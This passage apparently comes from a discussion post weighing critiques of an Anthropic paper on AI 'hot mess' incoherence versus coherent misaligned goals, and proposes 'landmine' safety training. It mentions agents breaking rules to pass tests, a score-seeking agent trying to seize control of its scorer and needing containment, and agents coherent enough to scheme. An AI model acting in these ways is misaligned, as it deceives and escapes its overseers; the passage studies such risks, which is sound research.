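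Critics reply that the data don't support this change of emphasis. RobertM says the change relies on the claim that larger models don't become more coherent, which he thinks the experiments contradict. He adds that the conclusions about alignment would be unjustified even if the experiments had supported that claim. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* objects that another explanation fits the results equally well. Kinne accepts that models' answers vary more on complex tasks and considers this a valuable finding, but she doesn't think organizations can use it to decide which failures to guard against. She worries that people will use the Anthropic paper to shape policy without reading it.

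The critics are right that the experiments didn't measure specification bias and that exam questions can't show how often models develop goals of their own. But the advice to take bad objectives seriously holds without those experiments, because better training brings a model closer to whatever its objective rewards. Recent incidents in which agents broke rules to pass tests also support that advice better than any exam result does. The advice to worry relatively less about coherent goals that nobody intended is much harder to justify.

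The two kinds of work may also overlap. An agent that has learned to seek high scores may try to gain control of whatever does the scoring. Its developers would then need to contain it, just as they would if it had developed some other goal by itself.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* reaches a different conclusion about what to prioritize from the same results. Besides agents that forget, it describes agents that never check for a danger they could easily have discovered, and agents that understand the situation but cause harm anyway because their values are wrong. Its author expects the last kind to be the rarest so far, although most alignment research focuses on it.

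One recommendation is to train AIs on "landmine" scenarios, in which one careless action would be catastrophic and the warning is either much earlier in the text or something the agent has to look for. Current training tasks usually provide good information and allow retries, so an agent has little reason to learn caution. To test whether this training is the right priority, researchers could give failing agents an easy way to ask for more information before the risky step. If the agents asked and then avoided the harm, their values were probably not the problem.

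Training of this kind would prevent accidents by making agents better at remembering what they are supposed to do and sticking to it. It would also increase the coherent fraction in Sohl-Dickstein's formula, so an agent with a bad goal would become more effective. The author acknowledges that people may one day regret making AIs coherent enough to scheme.
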